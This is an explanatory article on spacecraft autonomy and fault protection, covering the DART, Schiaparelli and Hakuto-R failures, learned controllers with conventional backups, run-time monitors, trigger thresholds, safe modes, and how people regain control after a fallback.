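NASA computer scientists had found an error of the same kind in 1997, using model checking, which explores every order in which a program's parts can run. They had checked only some of the code, and the deadlock was in another part. An unexpected reboot during a drive later led Perseverance's engineers to a related timing error. Rule-based software is also prone to faults like these, and an operator watching a display can notice the result but cannot foresee it.

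The stuck engine did little harm, partly because an ion engine pushes very gently and partly because controllers could end the experiment and return Deep Space 1 to its ordinary flight software.

### Learned controllers with a conventional one in reserve

The first learned controllers in orbit had a similar safeguard. On 30 October 2025, a team at the University of Würzburg let a neural network turn the small satellite InnoCube to a chosen orientation. The network had learned by trial and error entirely in simulation, and the manoeuvre took place within a nine-minute window.

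InnoCube also has a conventional controller, which computes the turning force from two numbers:

*τ* = −*k*₁*θ* − *k*₂*ω*

Here *θ* is the angle by which the satellite is off target and *ω* is how fast it is turning. Engineers choose *k*₁ and *k*₂. Unlike the network, this formula lets them predict how the satellite will respond. The team could compare the two controllers on the same satellite and return to the simple one.

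Five months earlier, on 27 May 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory had used a learned controller to fly Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that uses fans to move around inside the International Space Station. Training varied the robot's mass and destination so that the controller wouldn't depend on one set of conditions. Astrobee's standard controller was the obvious backup, and a slow robot in a cabin can't do much damage.

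A Stanford team gave its learned component less authority. On the same type of robot, a trained model suggested a first draft of a route, and a conventional optimiser turned the draft into a path that respected the safety limits. Planning was roughly 50 to 60% faster than when the optimiser started without a draft. Because the optimiser produced the final path, a bad draft could slow the robot down but not make it less safe.

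These trials were short, and people were ready to end them. They show that a network trained in simulation can control a real spacecraft, but not that it could do so unattended for years. A backup also helps only if something switches to it in time, so engineers place run-time monitors around such components to make the switch.

### DART: a collision with no means to intervene

DART, short for Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, cost NASA $110 million. It was meant to find MUBLCOM, an old military communications satellite, and manoeuvre close to it without help from the ground. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* explains that the designers considered a spacecraft that took no commands "philosophically consistent" with demonstrating autonomy.

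DART launched on 15 April 2005 and spent its first eight hours reaching a point 40 km behind MUBLCOM and 7.5 km below it. Ground operators had already noticed a problem with the navigation. When DART left for its close approach, they saw that it was using far too much propellant and would probably run out early, but they could not intervene. Less than 11 hours into the mission DART hit MUBLCOM, though both craft survived. Almost four minutes later DART's software, which had not detected the collision, calculated that the tank was nearly empty and started the planned departure.

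The navigation error began with a feature meant to help. DART constantly estimated its own position and speed and corrected the estimate with measurements. In simplified form,

new estimate = old estimate + *K* × (measurement − old estimate)

where the gain *K* sets how far the software trusts the measurement. When estimate and measurement disagreed too much, the software discarded the estimate and started again from the main GPS receiver. But that receiver's speed reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres a second. Left uncorrected, such an error adds up to 108 metres in three minutes. The gain was also too low to pull the estimate back, so the two drifted apart again and the software reset again, about every three minutes for the whole mission. Each time, the thrusters fired to correct errors that didn't exist.

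People had made all of this possible before launch. The team knew about the faulty speed reading but never installed the correction, since most of them thought the software didn't use that value. The simulator assumed a perfect receiver. Engineers lowered the gain shortly before launch and, under pressure to keep the date, didn't test the change properly. Investigators found that the original gain would have broken the cycle.

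Near MUBLCOM, DART was supposed to switch to a laser-based sensor that measured distance. To trigger the switch, it had to fly through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres, 200 metres behind the target, but it missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. From then on, the sensor gave DART an increasingly accurate direction to MUBLCOM but no distance, so it could aim accurately but could not determine when to stop.

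The last protection was a collision avoidance function, which activated 83 seconds before impact but used the same navigation data as the guidance system. At the moment of the collision, DART was approaching MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres a second, while its software calculated that MUBLCOM was 130 metres away and that DART was moving away from it. NASA's investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this kind have collision sensors completely independent of the main navigation. ESA's cargo ship ATV later had such sensors.

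Even the propellant limit was unreliable. The software overestimated how much gas DART had used, so the spacecraft ended its attempt with about 30% left. The error was on the cautious side, and investigators calculated that the remaining gas would have lasted only minutes longer.

By the time DART collided with MUBLCOM, its navigation had reset itself roughly 200 times. A simple operating limit, such as staying at least a kilometre from MUBLCOM after ten resets in an hour, could have caught the problem much earlier. It would have kept DART away without anyone on the ground having to intervene or know the cause.

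### Which failures a person could have prevented

A person with a stop button probably could not have prevented the collision in DART's last 83 seconds either. The position data on board were wrong, and nobody on the ground knew at the time that a collision had happened. Stepping in about three hours earlier would probably have worked, because operators had seen the navigation problem before the close approach began, and a command to stay away would have needed only one contact window.

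That would have saved MUBLCOM from the impact but probably not DART's mission. Holding position would also have used up propellant, because the resets continued. Finding the bad gain setting took an investigation, and DART had only a day, so saving the demonstration would have required better work before launch. The missing command link isn't among the root causes in NASA's overview, which concentrates on design, testing and management. The board's chairman said that removing any one of several errors would have prevented the mishap, according to *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft's Failure, Chief Investigator Says* (2006). A command link would have been useful because people can respond with it to errors they didn't predict.

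Remote Agent is the closest comparison because people noticed a fault in similar software and could act on it, though they lost three days. With Aeolus, people prevented a possible collision, but a person who missed a message had helped cause the emergency. In most of Starlink's 22 cases, an analyst would have had the same poor tracking data as the satellite and less time to use it. The exceptions might be cases involving satellites whose operators hadn't shared good data, which an analyst could sometimes have obtained by telephone.

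DART's designers could have added a receiver and one pause, 40 km from the target, where the spacecraft would wait for controllers' permission to continue. This would have left the demonstration almost intact. Orbital Express flew with such pauses two years later.

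## Detecting degraded conditions and triggering a fallback

DART's navigation system reset itself every three minutes, but the spacecraft kept flying towards its target because it had no onboard rule to stay away when this happened. The European Commission's expert group on AI, which defined the EU's oversight terms in 2019, also wanted AI systems to have a fallback plan for when something goes wrong. For example, a system can switch from a statistical procedure to a rule-based one, or ask a person before continuing.

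Asking a person for help works for a parked rover, but not for a spacecraft that has lost contact. The faults that make a spacecraft need help often break the link too. A satellite that starts to tumble swings its antenna away from Earth, and one with a nearly flat battery may have to switch off its transmitter. Even with a good link, the spacecraft must be able to pause while it waits for an answer, which a lander can't do in mid-descent.

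Switching to a rule-based procedure needs no communications link. It helps when a learned component has become unreliable, but much less when the data are bad, since rules give wrong answers on bad data too. Where there is time, a spacecraft can switch immediately, ask a human for help, and run the simpler procedure until someone replies.

The spacecraft first has to detect the problem by itself, using triggers, which are measured conditions that start a fallback. These conditions can occur even when no part is broken. Casasco describes an "exception manager" for future ESA landers that would also respond to poor performance and to larger outside disturbances than expected.

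### Limits, timers and reserves

In a limit check, the computer compares a measurement with a threshold, such as a battery temperature of 45 °C. Sensors occasionally produce wild values, so the check usually triggers only after several readings in a row are beyond the threshold. A limit check misses a sensor that has frozen at a normal value. It can also miss a loose connection that gives two bad readings and then a good one, because each good reading resets the count. A slow leak may go on for weeks before the pressure crosses its limit, so teams often set limits on the rate of change too.

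A watchdog timer guards against frozen software. The program has to reset a countdown regularly, and if it doesn't, the hardware restarts the computer. The timer can't catch a program that keeps running and produces nonsense, as DART's did. It may also miss a partial freeze like the deadlock in Remote Agent, unless every important part of the program has to report before the countdown resets. A restart can also be dangerous, for example while an engine is firing.

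A command-loss timer measures the time since the last valid command from Earth. When it runs out, the spacecraft tries its backup receiver or another antenna. The timer can't detect faults that leave the command link working, and it can't distinguish a broken receiver from a silent ground team. In April 1978 controllers sent Voyager 2 no commands for a week, so the probe switched from a working receiver to its backup, which turned out to be faulty. The probe later switched back, but the main receiver soon failed permanently, and Voyager 2 has depended on the faulty one ever since. The timer must be set longer than any planned silence, including the couple of weeks when the Sun blocks communication with Mars.

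A low-power trigger has to leave enough energy for the fallback. Suppose a satellite uses 120 W in safe mode and may have to wait 35 minutes for sunlight. It needs 70 watt-hours in the battery when the trigger fires, plus a margin for battery aging. Voltage alone gives little warning, because the voltage of many lithium batteries hardly changes until they are almost empty.

Propellant is harder to measure because the liquid floats around in the tank. Teams estimate what is left from the tank's pressure or by adding up thruster firings, and DART's estimate was wrong. A low tank is also a late sign of trouble. On DART, a limit on propellant used per hour would have given a much earlier warning than a limit on propellant remaining.

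### When measurements disagree

With two sensors, software can tell that one is wrong but not which. With three, it can go with the majority, but if two sensors share a flaw, the majority will be wrong. Hobbs and Li note that most aircraft carry three or four copies of important systems and use this kind of voting, but they doubt that it is the best remedy for AI, which can fail in unusual ways. Three copies of one neural network given the same image would all make the same mistake, so voting would not catch it.

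Software can also compare a measurement with a prediction. If *z* is the measurement, *ẑ* the prediction and *σ* the expected spread of the difference between them, the measurement passes when

|*z* − *ẑ*| ≤ *k* *σ*

where engineers choose *k*. ECSS gives an example in its machine learning handbook, in which a spacecraft approaches a target and an image-recognition model estimates the distance. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predicted motion with measurements, calculates the range in which the distance should lie. If the model's answer falls outside that range, the spacecraft can rely on its other sensors or back away.

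This check can miss an error that grows slowly. If the filter also uses the model's answers to update its prediction, the permitted range drifts with the error.

Detecting a disagreement is often easier than deciding what to do about it. DART's software relied on the measurement, which was wrong. The European lander Schiaparelli and the Japanese lander Hakuto-R Mission 1 used different rules for handling disagreements and also crashed.

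### Schiaparelli and the altitude below ground

Schiaparelli tested landing technology at Mars on 19 October 2016. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) presents the findings of the official inquiry, which Tolker-Nielsen chaired as ESA's inspector general.

The lander tracked its orientation by measuring how fast it was turning and adding up the rotation. When the parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, the lander swung back and forth faster than its inertial measurement unit could measure. The unit correctly flagged this saturation. But while the flag was set, the software calculated the orientation as if the lander were turning steadily at the highest rate the unit could measure. By the time the flag cleared, the estimated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, or almost upside down.

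According to an early ESA statement quoted in The Planetary Society's *Schiaparelli investigation update; crash site in color from HiRISE*, the saturation lasted about one second. An error of 165 degrees in that time implies an assumed rate of about 165 degrees a second. The engineers believed the flag lasted only 15 milliseconds, which at the same rate would have produced an error of about 2.5 degrees. Tolker-Nielsen said the landing would probably have succeeded in that case.

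The wrong orientation then corrupted the altitude. The radar measured the distance *r* to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software converted it to a height using the angle *θ* between that axis and the vertical. In simplified form,

*h* = *r* cos *θ*

The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a radar distance of 3.7 km becomes a height of −3.6 km, far below the surface.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
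|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The software triggers the parachute, and the measurement unit saturates a second or so later |
| 14:46:19 | The radar switches on and gives sound distances |
| 14:46:46 | The software accepts the radar data after more than 5 seconds of failed consistency checks |
| 14:46:49 | The lander drops its parachute and back shell |
| 14:46:51 | The thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop, with the lander about 3.7 km up |
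| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 metres a second |

The thrusters stopped because the lander's estimated energy, which combined its height and speed, fell below the cut-off threshold. A large negative height estimate put it below that threshold immediately.

The consistency check correctly detected that the radar and inertial measurements disagreed. But the designers had planned only for a faulty radar, not for a wrong orientation. Since the lander couldn't land without the radar, the software was designed to use it anyway once the check had failed for 5 seconds. It then combined a correct distance with a wrong angle. The radar echoes alone could have exposed the error, because an upside-down lander's radar would have been pointing at the sky.

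The inquiry recommended simple plausibility checks. An altitude can't be negative, for example, and it can't drop from 3.7 km to below zero in one second. Besides rejecting the false altitude, the lander needed another way to land, because a parachute alone can't slow it enough in the thin Martian air. The inquiry thought the radar could have been used to estimate the lander's tilt, and that a backup mode using that estimate might have landed it softly.

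No part of Schiaparelli is known to have failed before the crash. Later tests showed that this type of measurement unit works normally under such violent motion, and NASA's experience suggested that a parachute opening at that speed could swing the lander this fast. Checking for broken components would have found nothing, which is a good argument for triggers that test whether results are physically possible.

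### Hakuto-R and the cliff

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander during Hakuto-R Mission 1 on 26 April 2023. ispace (2023) traces the loss to a filter that was meant to protect the lander from a faulty altitude sensor.

On the way to its landing site, the lander crossed the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high. As the ground dropped away, the sensor correctly measured a sharp rise in altitude. But the reading differed from the software's estimate by more than the filter allowed, so the filter treated the sensor as faulty and blocked its readings from then on.

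The lander continued on its altitude estimate alone. It slowed to less than 1 metre a second, as planned, but the estimate reached zero while the lander was still about 5 km up. At that speed it would have needed well over an hour to reach the surface. It ran out of fuel on the way down and fell.

ECSS uses a hypothetical lunar lander to explain how to rank errors. Firing the engine too late would probably cause a crash, while firing too early would mostly waste fuel, which is the milder error if the lander has enough to spare. Hakuto-R did most of its braking 5 km too high and didn't have enough spare fuel, so either error can cause a crash when a lander carries little extra.

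ispace names a change of landing site as a major factor. It made the change after the critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations didn't adequately represent the terrain along the new route. The company investigated its own accident, but its account is believable, partly because it blames its own software and testing.

Hakuto-R's filter gave the estimate priority over the measurement, while DART's software did the reverse, so neither choice is a safe default. A third source can help. A terrain map could have shown that a 3 km jump was expected at that point in Hakuto-R's descent, and an estimated height of zero with no sign of touchdown was also a reason to doubt the estimate. For each pair of sources that could disagree, the team needs to work out what the spacecraft will do if either one is wrong.

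### Low confidence and unfamiliar input

Learned components need further triggers because they can give a plausible answer to an input they were never trained for. Many models report a confidence with each answer, so the obvious trigger is to fall back when it is low. But the number can be misleading. A typical classifier gives each possible answer a score *s* and converts the scores to shares of 100%:

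confidence in answer *i* = *e*^(*s*ᵢ) / Σ *e*^(*s*ⱼ)

Suppose a model can label images only as "cloud" or "clear ground", and an image of snow gets scores of 6 and 1. The model converts the scores into percentages that must add up to 100% for any image, so it labels the snow "cloud" with 99.3% confidence. A fallback triggered by low confidence would therefore miss confident mistakes, which are the most dangerous.

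Before the model uses new input, a distribution check compares it with the data used to train and test the model, for instance by brightness, contrast or the target's apparent size. If the input looks too different, the spacecraft can use a conventional method instead. ECSS suggests this for a model that predicts events in orbit, where the conventional tool is less precise but more reliable.

A check for unfamiliar images can detect differences only in the features it compares. If it compares only brightness and contrast, it could miss a satellite's broken solar panel, even when such damage is absent from the model's training data. Unfamiliar input can also be harmless, and on a first visit to an asteroid nearly every image would be unfamiliar.

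Physical measurements can catch some errors that both checks miss. If a model chooses the angle of the solar panels, temperature sensors on the spacecraft can roughly confirm which side faces the Sun. ECSS also describes a "referee" that gives the conventional system more weight as a lander nears the surface, where mistakes have worse consequences.

The handbook's advice on building such safeguards is "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". A second model may have been trained on the same kind of data and fail in the same conditions. The advice is a sensible default, but a learned detector can still be useful as an extra alarm, provided the spacecraft's safety doesn't depend on it.

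### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Run-time assurance applies similar checks to commands, using a simple monitor that can override a complex controller. Engineers have to show that the monitor recognises a dangerous command, always intervenes in time, and responds safely.

The complex controller can also be a person. Hobbs and Li treat the F-16's ground collision avoidance system as run-time assurance over a pilot, and report that it has saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft since 2014. Its designers ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. The system therefore waits until after a pilot would have pulled up.

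In ECSS's safety cage, the rules for a warning state either block a change or force one. If the warning region is too wide, the cage keeps interrupting a controller that is working properly, and if it is too narrow, the cage intervenes too late. According to the handbook, switching to the backup system can itself take the spacecraft through unsafe states. For instance, a spacecraft that turns its thrusters away from a target may swing a solar panel towards it.

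Docking shows how to calculate the last safe moment. A spacecraft closing at speed *v*, with braking *a* and a reaction time *τ*, needs a distance of

*d* = *v*²/2*a* + *vτ*

to stop. At 0.1 metres a second, with braking of 0.005 metres a second every second and a reaction time of 2 seconds, braking takes 1 metre and the reaction 0.2, so *d* is 1.2 metres. The monitor has to act before the gap is that small. (The numbers are invented.)

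Small errors change the stopping distance considerably. The spacecraft needs 1.95 metres to stop if its true speed is 0.13 metres a second, and 2.2 metres if half the braking thrust is missing. The trigger distance should cover the worst combination the team expects, plus any error in the distance measurement.

A spacecraft also has to come closer than 1.2 metres to dock at all, so a fixed boundary won't work. The permitted speed has to fall with distance:

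*v* = √(*a*²*τ*² + 2*ad*) − *aτ*

With 0.3 metres to go, this gives about 4.6 centimetres a second. The curve ends at whatever contact speed the docking mechanism can absorb.

The monitor depends on accurate measurements of distance and speed. DART's collision avoidance function had no independent measurements, but the Automated Transfer Vehicle's safety computer had its own sensors. ECSS likewise advises limiting the power supplies, memory and data connections that an important learned component shares with its safety cage.

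### The SAFEXPLAIN docking demonstration

SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded project that ran from 2022 to 2025, applied these ideas to spacecraft docking, where a learned model estimates the target satellite's position and orientation from greyscale camera images as the spacecraft approaches. The Italian company AIKO led this part of the project. AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* describes a system that combines redundancy, diagnostics and supervision and runs on a commercial NVIDIA computer.

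In a live demonstration, the team simulated an approach and introduced sensor noise, image delays and changes to the model. The diagnostics detected all of these faults, while a safety module continually assessed whether docking was still feasible. Delays add to *τ*, so in the invented docking example, an image that arrives one second late adds 10 centimetres to the stopping distance.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. AIKO doesn't say how many faults there were, how long they took to detect or how many false alarms occurred. The false alarm count matters because a detector that raised the alarm constantly would also catch every fault. The team also chose the faults, whereas Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R failed in conditions their designers hadn't prepared for.

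AIKO concludes that explainable autonomy in space is "a deployable reality", but a simulated approach on the ground can't establish that. In May 2026 Casasco still listed safety and fault management among the obstacles to using AI-based guidance and control in mission-critical systems. He recommended experiments in orbit to speed up its adoption.

### Why three alarms in a row may not be enough

Even an accurate detector can raise many false alarms because it makes so many checks. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly finds a fault in 0.1% of them, it raises 36 false alarms an hour, and a docking would be unlikely to finish if each one triggered a fallback.

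Suppose the spacecraft falls back only after three positive checks in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.001³, or one in a billion. The monitor then raises a false alarm about once in three years of continuous operation. The two extra checks delay the fallback by only 0.2 seconds, in which the spacecraft moves 2 centimetres.

In practice, errors often aren't independent. Glare from a solar panel can spoil every image for several seconds. Suppose errors still make up 0.1% of checks, but each has a 90% chance of being immediately followed by another. The errors then come in about 3.6 bursts an hour, and 81% of these bursts last at least three checks. This causes about three false alarms an hour, roughly 80,000 times as many as with independent errors.

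Requiring ten positive checks would still leave more than one false alarm an hour. Adding a check that doesn't share the cause of error, such as a radar that glare can't affect, or ignoring the camera while the panel is in view usually helps more. Teams can learn how errors cluster by recording long runs of realistic sensor data and measuring the length of each burst of errors.

Frequent false alarms also lead people to switch a system off. In one study that Hobbs and Li cite, a pilot said that a single mistake by the automatic ground collision avoidance system would probably be enough to make people switch it off.

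### Setting and testing a threshold

A threshold has to lie between the furthest that readings stray when everything is healthy and the point beyond which the fallback comes too late. In the docking example, that point is the stopping distance. If healthy readings can stray past it, no threshold will work, and the team has to improve the sensor, slow the spacecraft down or find a faster fallback.

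The team has to find the two values for the worst conditions as well as typical ones. Schiaparelli's engineers ran many simulations with randomly varied inputs, a standard method. Their model of the parachute left out important effects, so more runs of the same simulation couldn't have exposed the danger. Even so, some runs produced turning rates above 150 degrees a second, and the engineers didn't investigate what would happen in a worse case. Tolker-Nielsen recommends varying each input to see which ones matter most, then combining the worst values of those inputs.

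Tests also need to cover the whole chain from the sensor to the fallback. On Schiaparelli's test bench, engineers could check the inertial measurement unit's wiring and the sign of its signals, but couldn't feed simulated motion through it into the navigation software. When the supplier delivered the unit, nobody had measured how long its saturation flag lasted, and nobody tested saturation afterwards. A more complete test would saturate the sensor, freeze its readings, delay them and replace them with plausible but wrong values, then confirm that the fallback starts and leaves the spacecraft safe.

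Showing that false alarms are rare takes a long time. If they occur at random, a team needs a test of length

*T* = 3 / *λ*

without a single one to be 95% confident that the rate is below *λ*. For a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 hours, that is 3,000 hours, or about four months of continuous running. Recorded sensor data can shorten this because a computer can replay them faster than real time.

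The team should repeat the tests after any change that affects either end of the range. Hakuto-R's new landing site was such a change. Retraining a model is another, because the retrained model's errors may cluster differently even if it is more accurate overall.

### Who may change a trigger in flight

Teams need to be able to change thresholds in flight, because sensors age and some limits turn out to be wrong. Hobbs and Li also want risk settings to be adjustable, since an intervention that is welcome on one mission may be a nuisance on another. But a controller with 36 false alarms an hour will be tempted to silence the check completely, so the mission rules should settle who may do what before launch:

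- The software that a monitor supervises can't change or disable the monitor.
- The flight controller on duty may disable a check that is misfiring, but only for a set time, after which the spacecraft switches it back on by itself.
- A lasting change needs approval from the flight director and from an engineer who has repeated the threshold calculation.
- The display always shows which checks are off, who disabled them and when they will return.

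Some fallbacks must be turned off at certain times, such as safe mode during a Mars landing. The stored command sequence that turns a fallback off should also turn it back on, so that a lost link can't leave the spacecraft unprotected.

The engineer's calculation is needed because the same change can be harmless in one phase and dangerous in another. Raising the requirement from three positive checks to ten delays the response by 0.7 seconds. In that time, a spacecraft docking at 0.1 metres a second moves 7 centimetres, while a lander falling at 100 metres a second drops 70 metres.

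## What the spacecraft falls back to and how people regain control

Once a trigger has fired, the spacecraft needs a procedure that works despite whatever has gone wrong. Engineers usually prepare several, ranging from dropping a single task to shutting down almost everything. The safest choice depends on what the spacecraft is doing at the time.

### Five kinds of fallback

The table starts with the fallback that disrupts the mission least.

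| Fallback | Example | What still has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the task | A satellite with a weak battery switches off its instruments in the Earth's shadow | Nearly everything |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | InnoCube's conventional controller replaces its neural network | The sensors and actuators that both controllers use |
| Hold position | ATV stops on its way to the space station | Navigation, thrusters and propellant |
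| Retreat | ATV flies to a safe distance | Thrusters and a known safe direction |
| Enter safe mode | An orbiter turns its panels to the Sun and calls Earth | Power, a radio and rough pointing |

A reduced task can keep a mission useful for a long time. From 2014, NASA's SORCE satellite switched off all non-essential equipment each time it entered the Earth's shadow and switched it on again at sunrise. It still measured the Sun every day.

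Holding position near another object requires more of a spacecraft than retreating does. Two objects close together in orbit drift relative to each other unless one of them keeps correcting its motion, so a spacecraft with unreliable navigation may be safer retreating than holding position.

ECSS requires spacecraft to deal with each failure at the lowest level that can handle it and to pass it upwards only if that doesn't work. The ground is the highest level. A spacecraft may enter safe mode only when the failure affects a critical function of the whole spacecraft. ECSS (2008) also warned against overly cautious designs. If the software can trace a fault to one instrument, it shouldn't shut down the others.

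### Entering safe mode step by step

Even a spacecraft at Baker and Phillips's Level 0 enters safe mode by itself. The details vary, but on a solar-powered probe the entry might go like this:

1. The software suspends the stored command sequence, so that an old command can't turn the probe away from the Sun or switch an instrument back on.
2. It restarts the computer or switches to the backup. ECSS doesn't allow safe mode to rely on values left over from the previous mode, which may be out of date or wrong.
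3. It sheds loads, meaning that it switches off equipment the probe can survive without. Instruments may first have to close a cover or park a moving part. The receivers and essential heaters stay on.
4. It stops any tumbling, finds the Sun with simple sensors and turns the solar panels towards it.
5. It points an antenna at Earth, or uses one with a beam so wide that it needs little pointing. It then transmits slowly, starting with the data that tell controllers which mode the probe is in and why.
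6. It waits for commands and keeps checking its own condition.

ECSS recommends that a deep-space probe be able to survive in safe mode for at least ten days longer than the longest period in which the Sun blocks its signals. At Mars, the total is more than three weeks.

Some faults stop the probe from reaching safe mode. For example, a solar flare can blind the star tracker, a camera that works out the probe's orientation from the stars. ECSS then calls for survival mode, which keeps the spacecraft safe but may leave it spinning, with only an intermittent radio link. The spacecraft keeps trying to reach safe mode unless controllers have disabled these attempts.

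### F1 and F2: staying safe or going back to work

Safe mode protects a spacecraft but stops its mission. At F1, the lower of the two levels of fault handling in the 2008 standard, the spacecraft identifies and reports the fault, isolates the failed equipment and puts itself in a safe state. At F2, it also returns to a normal configuration, resumes its work and produces data again, within a time that the mission specifies.

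If a gyroscope fails while the spacecraft is out of contact, for example, an F1 spacecraft isolates it, enters a safe state and waits for instructions from controllers. On an F2 spacecraft, the software switches to a spare gyroscope and continues the mission, and controllers read about the failure later. People are out of the loop for the first response in both cases, but at F1 they decide when the mission resumes.

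F2 saves time but depends on a correct diagnosis. If an F1 spacecraft misidentifies the faulty part, it mostly loses time, but an F2 spacecraft may resume operations with the fault still present. Choosing a level for each kind of fault therefore makes sense, with F2 for well-understood failures where a tested spare is available and F1 for the rest.

The 2025 edition dropped the labels but kept the distinction. A spacecraft must survive in safe mode after failures it can't fix. It must also continue normal operations without ground contact for a set number of days, even after a failure it is designed to work through.

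### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is usually safe during cruise, when a probe coasts between planets and its path hardly depends on what its computer does for the next few days. It is more dangerous near the ground, where every second without thrust makes a crash more likely.

A lander has to keep flying with whatever still works, such as its remaining engines or a less accurate position estimate. In an invented example that uses real lunar gravity, a lander is 500 metres above the Moon and descending at 20 metres a second. If its engine stops for 10 seconds while the computer restarts, the lander falls 281 metres and speeds up to 36 metres a second. To stop in the remaining 219 metres, it needs more than twice the thrust it needed before.

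Casasco writes that landers today can only divert to another landing spot by manoeuvres that engineers allocated beforehand. For ESA's lunar lander Argonaut, the priority is to secure this basic ability. He also describes completed work on software that redistributes thrust when one of a rocket's several engines fails.

An engine burn to enter orbit has a deadline too. A probe arriving at Mars might have to fire its engine for at least 25 minutes within a 35-minute window. That leaves at most 10 minutes for interruptions, but an answer from Earth takes 34 minutes on the assumptions used earlier, so the software has to restart the engine itself or switch to a spare. Japan's Akatsuki probe fired its engine for less than three of the planned 12 minutes at Venus in December 2010, flew past the planet and needed five years to return. Its engine was damaged, so continuing the burn might not have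 put it into orbit.

Under ECSS, a probe that enters safe mode shortly before a critical manoeuvre must be able to go, on command from the ground, directly to a mode for changing orbit.

The standard also says that no normal operation, however critical, may require people to disable safe mode. A Mars lander can't follow this rule literally if safe mode would interrupt the landing. Its team would have to adapt the rule, which ECSS allows, or program the lander to respond differently to the same trigger during the descent.

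### OSIRIS-REx and the map of places not to touch

NASA's OSIRIS-REx probe could abort its most dangerous manoeuvre until almost the end. On 20 October 2020 it descended to the asteroid Bennu to touch the surface for a few seconds, collect dust and leave. Bennu was over 321 million km from Earth, according to UPI's *NASA's OSIRIS-REx TAGs Surface of Asteroid Bennu* (2020), so signals took about 18 minutes each way.

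During its descent, OSIRIS-REx photographed the surface and worked out its position by comparing the pictures with a catalogue of known features. The mission's *Natural Feature Tracking* explains that the probe also carried a hazard map of boulder heights and crater depths, with safe ground in green and unsafe ground in yellow or red. To draw the map, people looked for rocks that could damage the probe if it tipped by up to 25 degrees, according to a NASA video transcript on SciTechDaily.

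The mission's *TAG Technical Poster* (2020) describes the final decisions. About nine minutes before contact, the software predicted where the probe would touch down. At a height of 5 metres, with about a minute left, it updated the prediction, compared it with the map and decided whether to continue. If the predicted spot was unsafe, the probe would "wave off", cancelling the contact and backing away. Controllers received telemetry at a very low rate and could only follow events after the fact.

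People were out of the loop for this decision, but they had already made the difficult judgement about which ground was too dangerous, so the software only had to locate the spacecraft on their map.

After a wave-off, the probe could have tried again at Bennu. It had three bottles of nitrogen for stirring up dust, enough for three attempts, and it released the gas only on contact. Backing away at 5 metres would have used propellant and time but no nitrogen.

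The probe touched down within a metre of its target and stayed for about six seconds before backing away. The success is good evidence that the navigation worked, but it barely tested the wave-off decision, because the probe never had to reject a landing spot. That decision also relied on the same navigation as the descent, so if the probe had matched the wrong boulders, it could have looked up the wrong place on the map and found it marked safe.

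### New Horizons and the Pluto deadline

NASA's New Horizons probe lost contact with Earth on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto. It was moving too fast to enter orbit, so there could be no second attempt.

Lakdawalla (2015), in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*, reports the explanation that the project manager, Glen Fountain, gave two days later. The main computer was compressing science data while the team was writing the flyby commands into its permanent memory, and the processor couldn't do both. The probe switched to its backup computer, entered safe mode and stopped its observations. New Horizons runs on nuclear power and doesn't need to find the Sun, so in safe mode it points its antenna at Earth and waits for instructions.

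Engineers knew that the backup would take about an hour to start transmitting. They looked for its signal and found it within 90 minutes of losing contact. The signal had left the spacecraft more than four hours earlier, because a round trip took 8.8 hours, according to Sky & Telescope (2015).

NASA blamed a hard-to-detect timing flaw in the command sequence and found no hardware or software fault on the probe. Human commands had therefore caused the problem, and the onboard fault protection had responded as designed.

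The flyby commands had to start running on 7 July, which left time for about seven exchanges of messages with the spacecraft. New Horizons left safe mode on 5 July, but principal investigator Alan Stern decided not to resume science until the flyby sequence began, according to SpaceNews. The team used the time to load and verify the flyby commands, finish compressing the data and clear space for new observations.

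New Horizons lost 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the close approach, or 6%. *NASA's New Horizons on Track for Pluto Flyby*, a NASA release reposted by I-Connect007, puts the loss at less than 1% of the science. The figures can both be right because Stern weighted observations by distance, and the lost ones would have been made from millions of kilometres away. Protecting the flyby was worth this small loss.

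If the same fault had occurred during the flyby itself, the computer would have restarted and rejoined its command sequence in about seven minutes instead of entering safe mode, because the probe ran in "encounter mode" for those nine days. The team had scheduled each of the most important observations twice, at least that far apart, so that one restart couldn't ruin both. At about 14 km a second, New Horizons would have travelled some 440,000 km while waiting for a single reply from Earth.

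The probe behaved roughly like an F1 spacecraft before the encounter and more like an F2 spacecraft during it. People made that change in advance because waiting was about to have much worse consequences.

### Who decides during a fallback

The oversight level can change several times between the first fault and the return to normal. For an orbiter that has entered safe mode, the mission rules might look like this:

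| Stage | Who decides | What the spacecraft may do alone | Oversight level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger fires | The software | Start the fallback | Out of the loop |
| No contact yet | The software | Stay powered, warm and pointed, and try its other radios | Out of the loop |
| Diagnosis | The flight director | The same, plus send telemetry | Human decision for everything else |
| Leaving safe mode | The flight director | Carry out the whole change once approved | In the loop |
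| Trial period | The software, within tighter limits | Routine tasks that people can still stop in time | On the loop |
| Normal operation | As the mission graded each decision | As before, or less if the cause is unknown | As before |

During diagnosis, the people in charge know less than usual. They first have to find out which mode the spacecraft is in and which units it is using, because a command that is harmless in normal operation may do damage in safe mode. Taking over a task during a failure is also hard, as the experiments on supervisors found, but safe mode helps by giving people time.

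A spacecraft needs one order from the ground to leave safe mode. ECSS requires it to then complete the return to a normal mode without further help, which prevents a lost link from leaving it halfway between two modes. Controllers can leave individual functions disabled and restore them one at a time.

### What people need to know before restoring autonomy

Telemetry that looks normal is weak evidence that a spacecraft is ready, because safe mode switches off most of what could fail. A team should be able to answer these questions before it lets the software resume:

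- What caused the fault, and does that explanation fit all the telemetry?
- Has the team isolated the failed part, or shown that it works?
- Could the same conditions occur again in the next phase?
- Have the recovery commands worked in a simulator that starts from the spacecraft's present state?
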